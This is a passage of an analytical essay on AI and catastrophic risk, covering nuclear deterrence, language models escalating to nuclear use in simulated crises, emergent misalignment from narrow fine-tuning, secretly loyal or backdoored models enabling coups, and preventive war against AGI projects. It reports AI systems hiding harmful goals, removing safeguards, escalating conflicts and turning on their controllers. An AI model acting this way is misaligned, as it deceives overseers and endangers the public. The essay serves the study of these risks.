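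Fearon doubts that any state could reliably escape this problem, even with AGI. If one country tried to make its rival's weapons useless, the rival would work hard to counter the attempt, and could do so in many ways without AGI of its own. Besides using missiles, a desperate country could smuggle nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities and leave them there. Fearon largely agrees with Edward Geist of the research organization RAND, who argued in a 2023 book that advances in AI are unlikely to make a fully disarming first strike possible.

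In 2018 Geist and his colleague Andrew Lohn had also warned that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. The two positions are compatible, because part of the warning was that AI could do this even if it did not work as feared.

Fearon's argument is convincing about the long run, but countermeasures take time, and he concedes that an arms race to restore secure retaliation could bring new risks. For example, a country might smuggle bombs into a rival's cities only as a deterrent, but a government that discovered one in its capital would probably think an attack had begun.

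### Acting on false beliefs

A government can act on a mistaken belief about a rival's AI. Suppose that in a crisis it expects a loss F if it strikes first, because some of the rival's weapons would survive, and a larger loss S if the rival strikes first. It puts the chance of a rival attack at q and expects no war if neither side attacks. The expected loss from waiting is then q × S, so striking first looks better whenever q is greater than F/S.

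If both sides have secure forces, F and S are almost equal, so the government would have to be nearly certain that an attack was coming. The required probability would fall to 50% if the government believed that striking first would halve its losses, and to 10% if it believed that striking first would cut them by 90%.

Fear of a rival's AI can make a first strike look better to a government in two ways. A rival that seems able to destroy the government's weapons has more reason to attack, so q rises. Waiting also looks worse, because the government could lose its weapons before it could use them. All of these numbers are beliefs, so the fear can have this effect even if the AI does not work. The security scholar Jean-Marc Rickli, whom Vold and Harris quote, calls the "simple misperception of the adversary's AI capabilities" destabilizing in itself.

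False confidence is dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already hacked its systems. Each side could then expect to win. Both sides could also expect to win if they had different estimates of what AI adds to military power.

These beliefs would be hard to correct. A country can let inspectors count its missiles, but it cannot easily prove that it lacks a secret method of tracking submarines. If it does have one, showing how well the method works could teach the rival how to hide its submarines.

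A frightened government could respond without attacking, by moving its weapons, building more of them or preparing to launch as soon as it detected incoming missiles. These responses are more plausible than a deliberate first strike, which still invites retaliation. But launching on warning leaves very little time to discover that the warning is false.

### Warning and advice

Governments could use AI to detect an attack, judge whether a warning is genuine and suggest a response, which might make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI might be less prone than people to emotion and to some errors of judgement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that developers could train a system to give especially reliable advice.

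Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. About ten of every eleven alarms would then be false. People would need time to check each alarm, but AI could reduce that time by speeding up military operations on both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that shorter decision times could lead to more errors and make hotlines between leaders less useful.

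Developers also have no record of nuclear wars between major powers on which to train a system, so they would have to rely on exercises, simulations and human judgements. James Johnson, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, warns that training AI on human data could build the biases of states and designers into weapon systems. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, has argued that AI is poorly suited to tasks that require empathy and an understanding of context. He suggests that a system programmed to assume that everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

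An enemy could also try to fool the system, a danger Geist and Lohn raised in 2018. Rendall and colleagues note extensive evidence that people can manipulate today's most advanced AI systems. A warning system might therefore do better than human analysts in ordinary conditions but worse in a war, and leaders who had come to trust it over years of peace might be slow to notice that it was failing.

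### Letting a machine launch

The Soviet Union set a precedent for automating part of the launch decision when it built "dead hand", a system meant to ensure that its forces could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

Such a system is meant to be defensive, since killing a country's leaders achieves much less if its missiles will launch anyway. Rendall and colleagues think that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, because they have the most reason to fear a disarming attack.

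*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. But the same loss of control would make a mistake much harder to stop, because a leader who doubts a warning can wait, while an automatic system would do whatever its designers had specified.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged, in varying terms, to leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not North Korea or Israel. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, according to a Reuters report cited in the Perry World House collection.

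These pledges make it less likely that a government will openly give AI the power to launch. It is harder to know whether governments would keep them in a war. Governments do not let foreigners inspect their launch software, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit.

The pledges also allow AI at every step before the decision. A president with ten minutes to act might see only a summary of the attack and a short list of options, both written by AI. The president would still have formal control, but little chance to form an independent view.

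### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what language models do when they play national leaders or advise them. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated the conflict, and the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues used a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in the same situation.

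Payne's 2026 study used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then chose an action. The announcement could be a bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

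In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes on military targets. The only exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model in Payne's games | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
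| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes. Both choices became all-out war because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and misunderstandings. A policy of stopping just short of all-out war can therefore still lead to it by accident.

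GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

The game probably encouraged some of this aggression, because it had winners and losers and some scenarios described an opportunity that might not come again. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. He describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often AI advice would lead to nuclear use in a real crisis.

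Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked for single decisions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model advised. The models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

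Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Payne's rate was still twice that, perhaps because his models were responding to an aggressive opponent and trying to win.

The answers in Jensen and colleagues' study were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be completely different. Consistent answers were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

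The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on how the scenario was worded. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy, since some countries do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

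Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser could suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. Across all topics, the models mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study also had no human answers for comparison. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested how a leader would respond to a model's advice, although advice is the main way AI could influence a nuclear decision if governments keep their pledges.

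## AI built or altered to do harm

In malevolent AI, someone wants the system itself to do harm. That is a worse intention than wanting to win a war, as an army does when it buys autonomous weapons, or wanting good advice, as a government does when it consults a language model in a crisis.

A malevolent AI could keep trying to cause harm without its maker. By contrast, a person who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a toxin is misusing an ordinary system. The chatbot has no goal of poisoning anyone, and the plan ends if the person gives up. Misalignment can also leave an AI with harmful goals, but nobody chose them. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts a catastrophe as misuse if human decisions are its main cause, and excludes cases in which the AI clearly acts against its operators' decisions. A project to build a murderous AI could therefore begin as misuse but no longer fit that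 definition if its makers lost control of the AI.

### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) classifies dangerous AI by when and why it became dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after it is deployed, and the cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, something in its environment, or a change it makes to itself.

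| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Military robots and cyber weapons; sabotage by an insider | Hackers reverse a system's objective; a user orders it to commit crimes |
| By mistake | Design errors, including goals that conflict with human values | Undetected bugs; misheard or badly thought-out commands |
| Environment | An AI that arrives complete from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A hardware fault or cosmic ray flips a crucial bit |
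| Independently | A self-improving system stops following its built-in rules | A superhuman system removes its safeguards or pretends to be harmless |

The top row is broader than malevolent AI, since it also includes normal systems given criminal orders and weapons that their owners consider legitimate. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people will disagree about which systems are malevolent and which are just better weapons.

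He argues that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can also include every other kind of flaw. He adds that sceptics often dismiss AI risks as side effects that a future design might avoid, but that they cannot say this about a system designed to be dangerous.

His reply to the sceptics is sound, but his main argument proves less than he claims. A bug that made a system misread its orders would ruin it as a weapon, so a competent attacker would leave the bug out. Even if the worst possible AI is one built to do harm, the risk also depends on how often anyone builds it. Very few developers want a catastrophe, but any developer can make a mistake, including the richest and most trusted.

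Malice is harder to deal with than error in one respect, because a developer who finds a dangerous mistake usually wants to fix it, while a malicious developer will cheat on the safety tests. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) say in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that a safety mechanism is not functional unless it is designed to resist malevolent people. That is too strict, since a smoke alarm is worth having even though an arsonist can take out the battery. But their point is a good reason not to rely on safeguards that a developer can switch off without anyone else's agreement.

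### Who would want one

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, list eleven kinds of people and organizations that might build malevolent AI, including militaries, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly, doomsday cults, criminals, suicidal people, and unethical AI safety researchers who want to justify their funding. Corporations need customers and dictators need subjects, so few on the list would want everyone dead.

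In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres discusses people who might destroy humanity if they could, though almost none of them have ever had the means. They include apocalyptic believers, extreme environmentalists, people who think that ending life would end suffering, and individuals who simply hate humanity.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a lot of money, and it tried to make biological weapons before its nerve gas attack. Its attempts with botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no known deaths, so money and scientific training may not be enough to make biological weapons that work. A sufficiently capable AI could supply some of the skill that the cult lacked.

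David Althaus and Tobias Baumann are more concerned about leaders. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), they discuss dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and argue that psychopathic, narcissistic and sadistic traits can coexist with the ability to gain power. Such leaders already have armies and budgets. But those three killed millions while trying to rule or reshape societies, and none set out to exterminate humanity.

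Power is therefore a more likely motive than extinction. Pistono and Yampolskiy accept that wanting to subjugate a group, or just to gain an advantage over it, is enough reason to want a malevolent AI. But the Center on Long-Term Risk rates a lasting, expanding totalitarian regime built on AI as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, though it says these ratings are based on intuition.

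### Access to a capable model

How far someone can change a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples they choose. Someone who has the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, can retrain the model freely and remove its safety training. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) therefore describes publishing the weights as the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. A thief who copied secret weights could change the model about as freely as the company that trained it.

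Pistono and Yampolskiy say a malevolent project would benefit from closed source code and from the lack of an expert board to review dangerous research. A group could prevent the creation of a global board by spreading doubt about the danger, or it could persuade one small country to stay outside a treaty. Closed code would hide the group's work from everyone else. They concede that open code could let less skilled people turn a safe system into a malevolent one.

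That concession matters more now than it did in 2016. Programmers can read open source code and fix the problems they find, but nobody can yet check a model's weights for harmful goals with the same confidence. A company also cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Openly available models lag behind the best closed ones. If they match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in 2027, as AISI thinks they could, the lag will be four to sixteen months. During that time, defenders can use a better model than outsiders who rely on open models. The lag does not protect against people inside the leading companies.

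Openness therefore helps some attackers and hinders others. Published weights would help a cult, but secret weights could give a few executives abilities that nobody else can match or inspect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge both dangers and add that open models help independent researchers work on safety.

### Making a harmful goal hold

It is fairly easy to get a model to write hateful things, but getting it to work towards one harmful goal for months, through situations its maker never anticipated, means solving the same alignment problem as getting it to pursue a good goal.

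Suppose a plan takes 1,000 steps and fails if the AI lapses even once, by refusing an order or warning someone. If the AI has a 99.9% chance of keeping to its goal at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance that it never lapses is about 37%. At 99.99% per step, the chance is about 90%. A real system might recover from some lapses, but it would also have to be competent at every step.

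If the goal does not hold, a weak system would just be a poor weapon, but a very powerful one might pursue a goal nobody chose. That would be an accident of the kind described in the superintelligence argument. Someone who wanted everyone dead might not mind such an accident, because an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone anyway, but someone who wanted to rule would mind very much.

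### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can make a model's behavior hostile in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The altered model then produced harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

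The rate depended heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than fine-tuning it on insecure code. They also caused misalignment in a reasoning model by rewarding it for bad answers, without giving it any to imitate. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sports. Each model gave eight answers to each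 of 168 prompts from outside those subjects, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned.

The hostility seems to come from characters that models learn about before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the altered models reduced misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. They then looked for likely sources of these patterns in a million web documents of the kind used in training, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

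Some models are more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. In most cases where misalignment appeared, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 13 sets of training data. Each model was scored on the rise in its rate of bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, or (r₁ − r₀)/(1 − r₀), where r₀ is the rate before training and r₁ the rate after it. A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565.

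They found no clear relationship with size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. The results may differ partly because Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on insecure code, which seems to be a fairly weak trigger. But their correlation was even stronger in a second test with medical data, so the question remains open.

These experiments suggest that the first part of the third condition is easy to meet but the rest is hard. Training of this kind may make an assistant unpleasant without making it a capable attacker. A model that gives hostile answers a third of the time is far too unreliable to carry out a long plan. In Domingues and colleagues' study, all eight models also became less coherent on average. Deception increased in every model, but the smallest changes were in behaviour related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

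The hostility can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless training examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a small amount of further training can likewise undo safety training.

None of these researchers was trying to build a competent malevolent agent. A designer with that aim would train directly for the harmful goal and test whether it lasted. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how easily a model can turn hostile than of how dangerous a determined designer could make one.

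### Systems secretly loyal to a few

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a designer who wants power could build AI systems that do their ordinary work well while secretly advancing the interests of one person or a small group, much as a human spy does. They think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to try this, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try it.

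In one scenario, a company first replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. The executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation passes that loyalty to the next. Governments and armed forces eventually buy the models without knowing about the loyalty. The executive can then use military AI to carry out a coup. The coup would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

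A head of state could openly insist that military robots follow his orders as commander-in-chief, and developers under pressure might leave it unclear what the robots should do when an order is illegal. Davidson and colleagues regard people's reluctance to obey illegal orders as a crucial check on power, but robots might carry those orders out.

Secret loyalties are harder to create than ordinary backdoors. With a backdoor, a rare phrase might trigger one behaviour the designer chose in advance. A secretly loyal system would have to work out for itself how to help its master in new situations and when to do nothing, which makes its harmful goal particularly hard to maintain.

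In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The work would involve many technical staff, any of whom might reveal it, and the deceptive models that researchers had built were easy to expose. If AI research were automated, many of those staff would no longer be needed. Companies already use coding agents for some of this work, so a company attempting such a project in secret may now need to involve fewer people.

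Auditors could look for secret loyalties by testing a model in many situations, examining its internal activity and searching its training data. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona measure sometimes revealed misalignment before the model's answers did, which gives some grounds for optimism. But their models had not learned to hide anything, and a secretly loyal model need not have a toxic persona. Auditors might also have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its systems.

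Davidson and colleagues recommend security that even senior executives cannot bypass. They also want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company could not control all of it.

A coup leader would be in danger too. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. The attempt could therefore give misaligned systems a good opportunity to take power themselves. Davidson and colleagues likewise describe a coup that succeeds at first, but then the AI systems behind it turn on its leaders.

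### Facing other people's AI

People with their own AI would resist even an AI that reliably pursued a harmful goal. Yampolskiy mentions the idea that an early, benevolent superintelligence might prevent anyone from building a malevolent one. He doubts this would work, partly because the malevolent system might be built first.

Pistono and Yampolskiy expect a malevolent AI to stay hidden and use military force only if everything else failed. It might earn money through companies that look normal, influence legislation, and encourage governments to distrust one another. This is a plausible way for a weaker side to survive, but each transaction and message would give defenders another chance to notice the AI. To stay hidden for years, it would need to be much more capable than the systems looking for it.

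An outsider with an open-weight model would start at a disadvantage, and to cause an existential catastrophe would need an attack that is much easier to carry out than to defend against. The obvious candidate is a contagious pathogen, for which the main obstacles are materials and practical skill. An insider at a leading company might start with the best AI in the world, but is much more likely to want power than extinction. The people who most want to destroy humanity therefore tend to be the worst placed to do it with AI, at least while capable models remain hard to obtain.

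### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI easier to align could make malevolent AI more likely, even though it could also reduce the risk that a misaligned AI might seize power for itself. They define AGI as AI superior to humans at virtually every cognitive task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. An aligned AGI would do what some group of people wanted, and that group could use it to dominate everyone else. Such deliberate misuse depends on a degree of alignment, because nobody can carry out a complicated plan with a system that does not follow instructions.

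Alignment does not by definition endanger outsiders, since a system aligned with everybody's interests would have no outsiders to harm. But most alignment techniques can serve other goals just as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a model's training feedback comes from another AI, as admitting that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

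An AI system could be permanently aligned with its owners' present goals, or it could follow its owners whenever they change their minds. The second kind lets people correct mistakes, but it is also more useful to a would-be dictator, who could change plans along the way.

Developers could try to train AI to resist misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a superhuman agent that wanted to resist would probably succeed most of the time, but they doubt that companies will build such an agent, because customers want assistants that follow instructions. Safety researchers also often want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or retrain it, and a thief or a coup leader could exploit that.

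Another reply is that much of this danger would exist even without safety research. Companies have a commercial reason to make AI follow instructions, since they cannot sell an AI that ignores its customers. Further work on hidden or unintended goals might then prevent accidents while giving malicious users little new help. This seems right for some research, such as tests for deception, but less so for techniques that give finer control over a model's goals. Leaving powerful AI misaligned would be a terrible way to stop a dictator, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not propose it.

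They acknowledge that their conclusion is speculative and that they examined only a few techniques. They see more promise in governance and in robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it. Independent risk assessments, legal liability and checks on customers could reduce both dangers. Slowing the race between developers could also reduce both, because a rushed company has less time to test what its AI is trying to do or to find out who is using it.

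## Why a state might attack a rival's AGI project

A government may see a rival's AGI project as a threat even if the people building it mean no harm. It might believe that AGI will give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, or that the rival will lose control of the system and endanger every country. If the government also expects its own position to worsen and cannot trust the rival's promises, it may decide to attack while it still can.

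A private company's project could also be a target. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that governments can buy AI from companies or work closely with them, and that foreign rivals may think these ties are closer than they are. They cite research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that played the board game Go at a superhuman level, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

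### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so two countries should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is that they misjudge each other's strength or determination. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a settlement to war, but one would have reason to break it later and the other knows this.

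The problem is worst when power is shifting. A country that is getting stronger cannot guarantee that it will stay generous once it no longer needs to be. A declining country may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

For example, two countries might be competing for control of a disputed region that is worth 1 now and 1 later. The declining country has a probability p of winning a war now, and victory would give it the region in both periods. War would also do it damage worth c, so the expected value of fighting now is 2p − c.

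If the declining country keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it now is the whole region, worth 1. Later, the rival will offer only what the declining country could get by fighting then, which is q − k, where q is the declining country's later chance of winning and k is its later cost of war. If q − k is negative, fighting would be worse than getting nothing, so the rival need not offer anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + max(0, q − k) to the declining country.

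If p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and c = k = 0.3, war is worth 1.3 to the declining country and peace is worth at most 1.0, so it attacks even if the rival offers it the whole region today.

Both countries would prefer a deal in which the declining country got everything now and half later. It would receive 1.5, and the rival would receive 0.5, compared with only 0.1 from a war in which it suffered the same losses. But when the time came to hand over half the region, the rival would have no reason to do it. The declining country can foresee this, so it would not trust the rival's promise.

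A smaller decline would not cause a war. If q were 0.7, peace could be worth 1.4, which is better than fighting. With these costs, the declining country prefers war only if q falls below 0.6. The attack must also be likely to succeed. At q = 0.1, war is better only if p is above 0.65. For an attack on an AGI project, success would mean stopping the rival for good, or at least for as long as it mattered.

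### What would outweigh nuclear retaliation

If the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, c and k rise to 1.5. War is then worth 0.1 and peace is still worth 1.0, so the declining country does better to accept its decline, even though it will lose just as much power as before.

War would become the better choice again only if the declining country held some further belief about AGI or the attack. The table lists three such beliefs, keeping p at 0.8 and q at 0.1.

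| Case | War now | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear retaliation (c = k = 0.3) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Certain nuclear retaliation (c = k = 1.5) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% chance of nuclear retaliation | 1.06 | 1.0 |
| Certain retaliation, but the rival's lead lasts three later periods | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Certain retaliation, but domination by the rival costs a further 2 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

A government might believe that a limited attack would probably not provoke nuclear retaliation. In the example, it attacks if it puts the chance of retaliation below 25%.

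A state might also believe that its rival's lead would last. An ordinary military advantage fades as other countries catch up, but Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as one that its holder can sustain indefinitely. When three later periods are at stake instead of one, even a war with certain nuclear retaliation looks better than peace. A government that expects to catch up within a few years has much less reason to attack.

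Finally, the government might think that domination would be worse than losing a region, because its country could lose its independence or its people could be killed. War becomes the better choice if this extra loss is greater than 1.125, allowing for the 20% chance that the country loses the war and is dominated anyway.

A government is unlikely to be certain that it will be dominated. According to Patell and Guest, a rival of the United States might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would want to use it against that rival. Suppose domination would be a loss of 5. If the government thinks each of these three conditions is 70% likely given the ones before, the chance of domination is 34% and the expected loss is about 1.7, so it attacks. If it thinks each is 50% likely, the chance is 12.5% and the expected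 loss is about 0.6, so it waits. The United States might therefore avoid a war by making its rivals only somewhat less afraid.

The fear of domination also depends on AGI being able to defeat the declining country's nuclear weapons, which Fearon doubts. In the Perry World House collection, he gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

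Fearon concludes that the chance of sudden military dominance through AGI is too small to justify an attack. He also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Building AGI first would make little sense, in his view, because nobody could be trusted with it.

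His argument is a good reason for governments not to attack, but they may not accept it. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a mistaken fear of losing their nuclear deterrent could be enough to motivate an attack.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles, which they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

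The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to stop a country from breaking a promise today might be too small later. If AGI made the country enormously rich, for instance, forfeiting a large sum of money would no longer deter it. The type shift problem is that intentions change. A president may be sincere but cannot guarantee what a successor will do, and may also be tempted by power that no previous president has had.

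Governments often make a promise more believable by stating it publicly, so that breaking it would damage their reputation. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries can normally retaliate by refusing to cooperate in future, but a country that dominated all the others might not care.

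A government could instead try to limit or remove its own ability to attack rivals later. This would solve more of the problem because the rival would not have to trust anyone's intentions. But Patell and Guest acknowledge that restraint would be hard to guarantee if everyone knew that the United States would be the only country with powerful AI. Doing so might take both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, though the worried country would first have to let its rival build AGI.

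Promises are even less useful against the danger that an AI escapes control, because a developer cannot guarantee the behaviour of a system it does not understand. However, both governments would share an interest in avoiding that disaster, so convincing evidence that the system was dangerous might persuade the rival to stop. Evidence that AGI would make the rival dominant might instead encourage it to continue. An attack would achieve little if other countries, or the attacker itself, kept building the same kind of system.

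### The Manhattan Trap

The reasons for racing to build superintelligence can also be reasons for attacking whoever is ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two assumptions behind the argument that the United States should build superintelligence before China does. The first is that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

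Katzke and Futerman point out that if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence, though they do not claim that either assumption is true. If a lead would be decisive, China could no more tolerate an American lead than the United States could tolerate a Chinese one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on the same motive in MAIM, their proposal for deterrence by sabotage.

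Attacking the United States could lead to a nuclear war, which might be as bad for the attacker as American superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the attacker might expect to keep the war limited. It could use cyber attacks, conventional weapons or possibly a few tactical nuclear weapons to destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead. The option of a non-nuclear attack could make war more likely, because leaders might think they could avoid severe retaliation.

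Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race to superintelligence without a significant risk of war. Its rivals could fail to recognize the importance of superintelligence, the country could hide its progress, or its rivals could think they had a good enough chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman reject the first possibility because it would remove the reason for racing. They consider secrecy unlikely, since a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. A close race might discourage an attack, but it would leave nobody time for safety.

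Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little by racing. If China cannot steal the research, it has more reason to use force.

The argument is strongest against people who say a race is necessary because China already understands what superintelligence would mean. It is weaker against someone who thinks China is sceptical today but might not be in a few years. That person could, without contradicting themselves, want the United States to build superintelligence before China changes its mind, though the plan would be very risky because a successful project might itself change China's mind.

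An attacker would also find it hard to time a strike. Katzke and Futerman say that a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in capability, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress or interfere once they saw where it was heading. But a jump that fast would leave little time to notice it and respond. A country might therefore have to start a war based on a forecast, because by the time it had clear evidence it could be too late.

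Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries behind in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is only weak evidence, because the outcome of such a game depends heavily on how its designers and players think AI will work. Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to check that each side is complying, so that countries wouldn't have to rely on promises from one that had already gained the advantage.

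### Attacks on nuclear programmes

According to Rendall and colleagues, countries have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The closest comparisons to deciding whether to attack an AGI project are decisions about whether to attack another country's nuclear programme.

In the late 1940s, Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and John von Neumann still favoured an attack in 1950. NSC-68, a secret policy paper written that year for President Truman, rejected preventive war. It predicted that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that Soviet armies could still overrun much of Europe and Asia.

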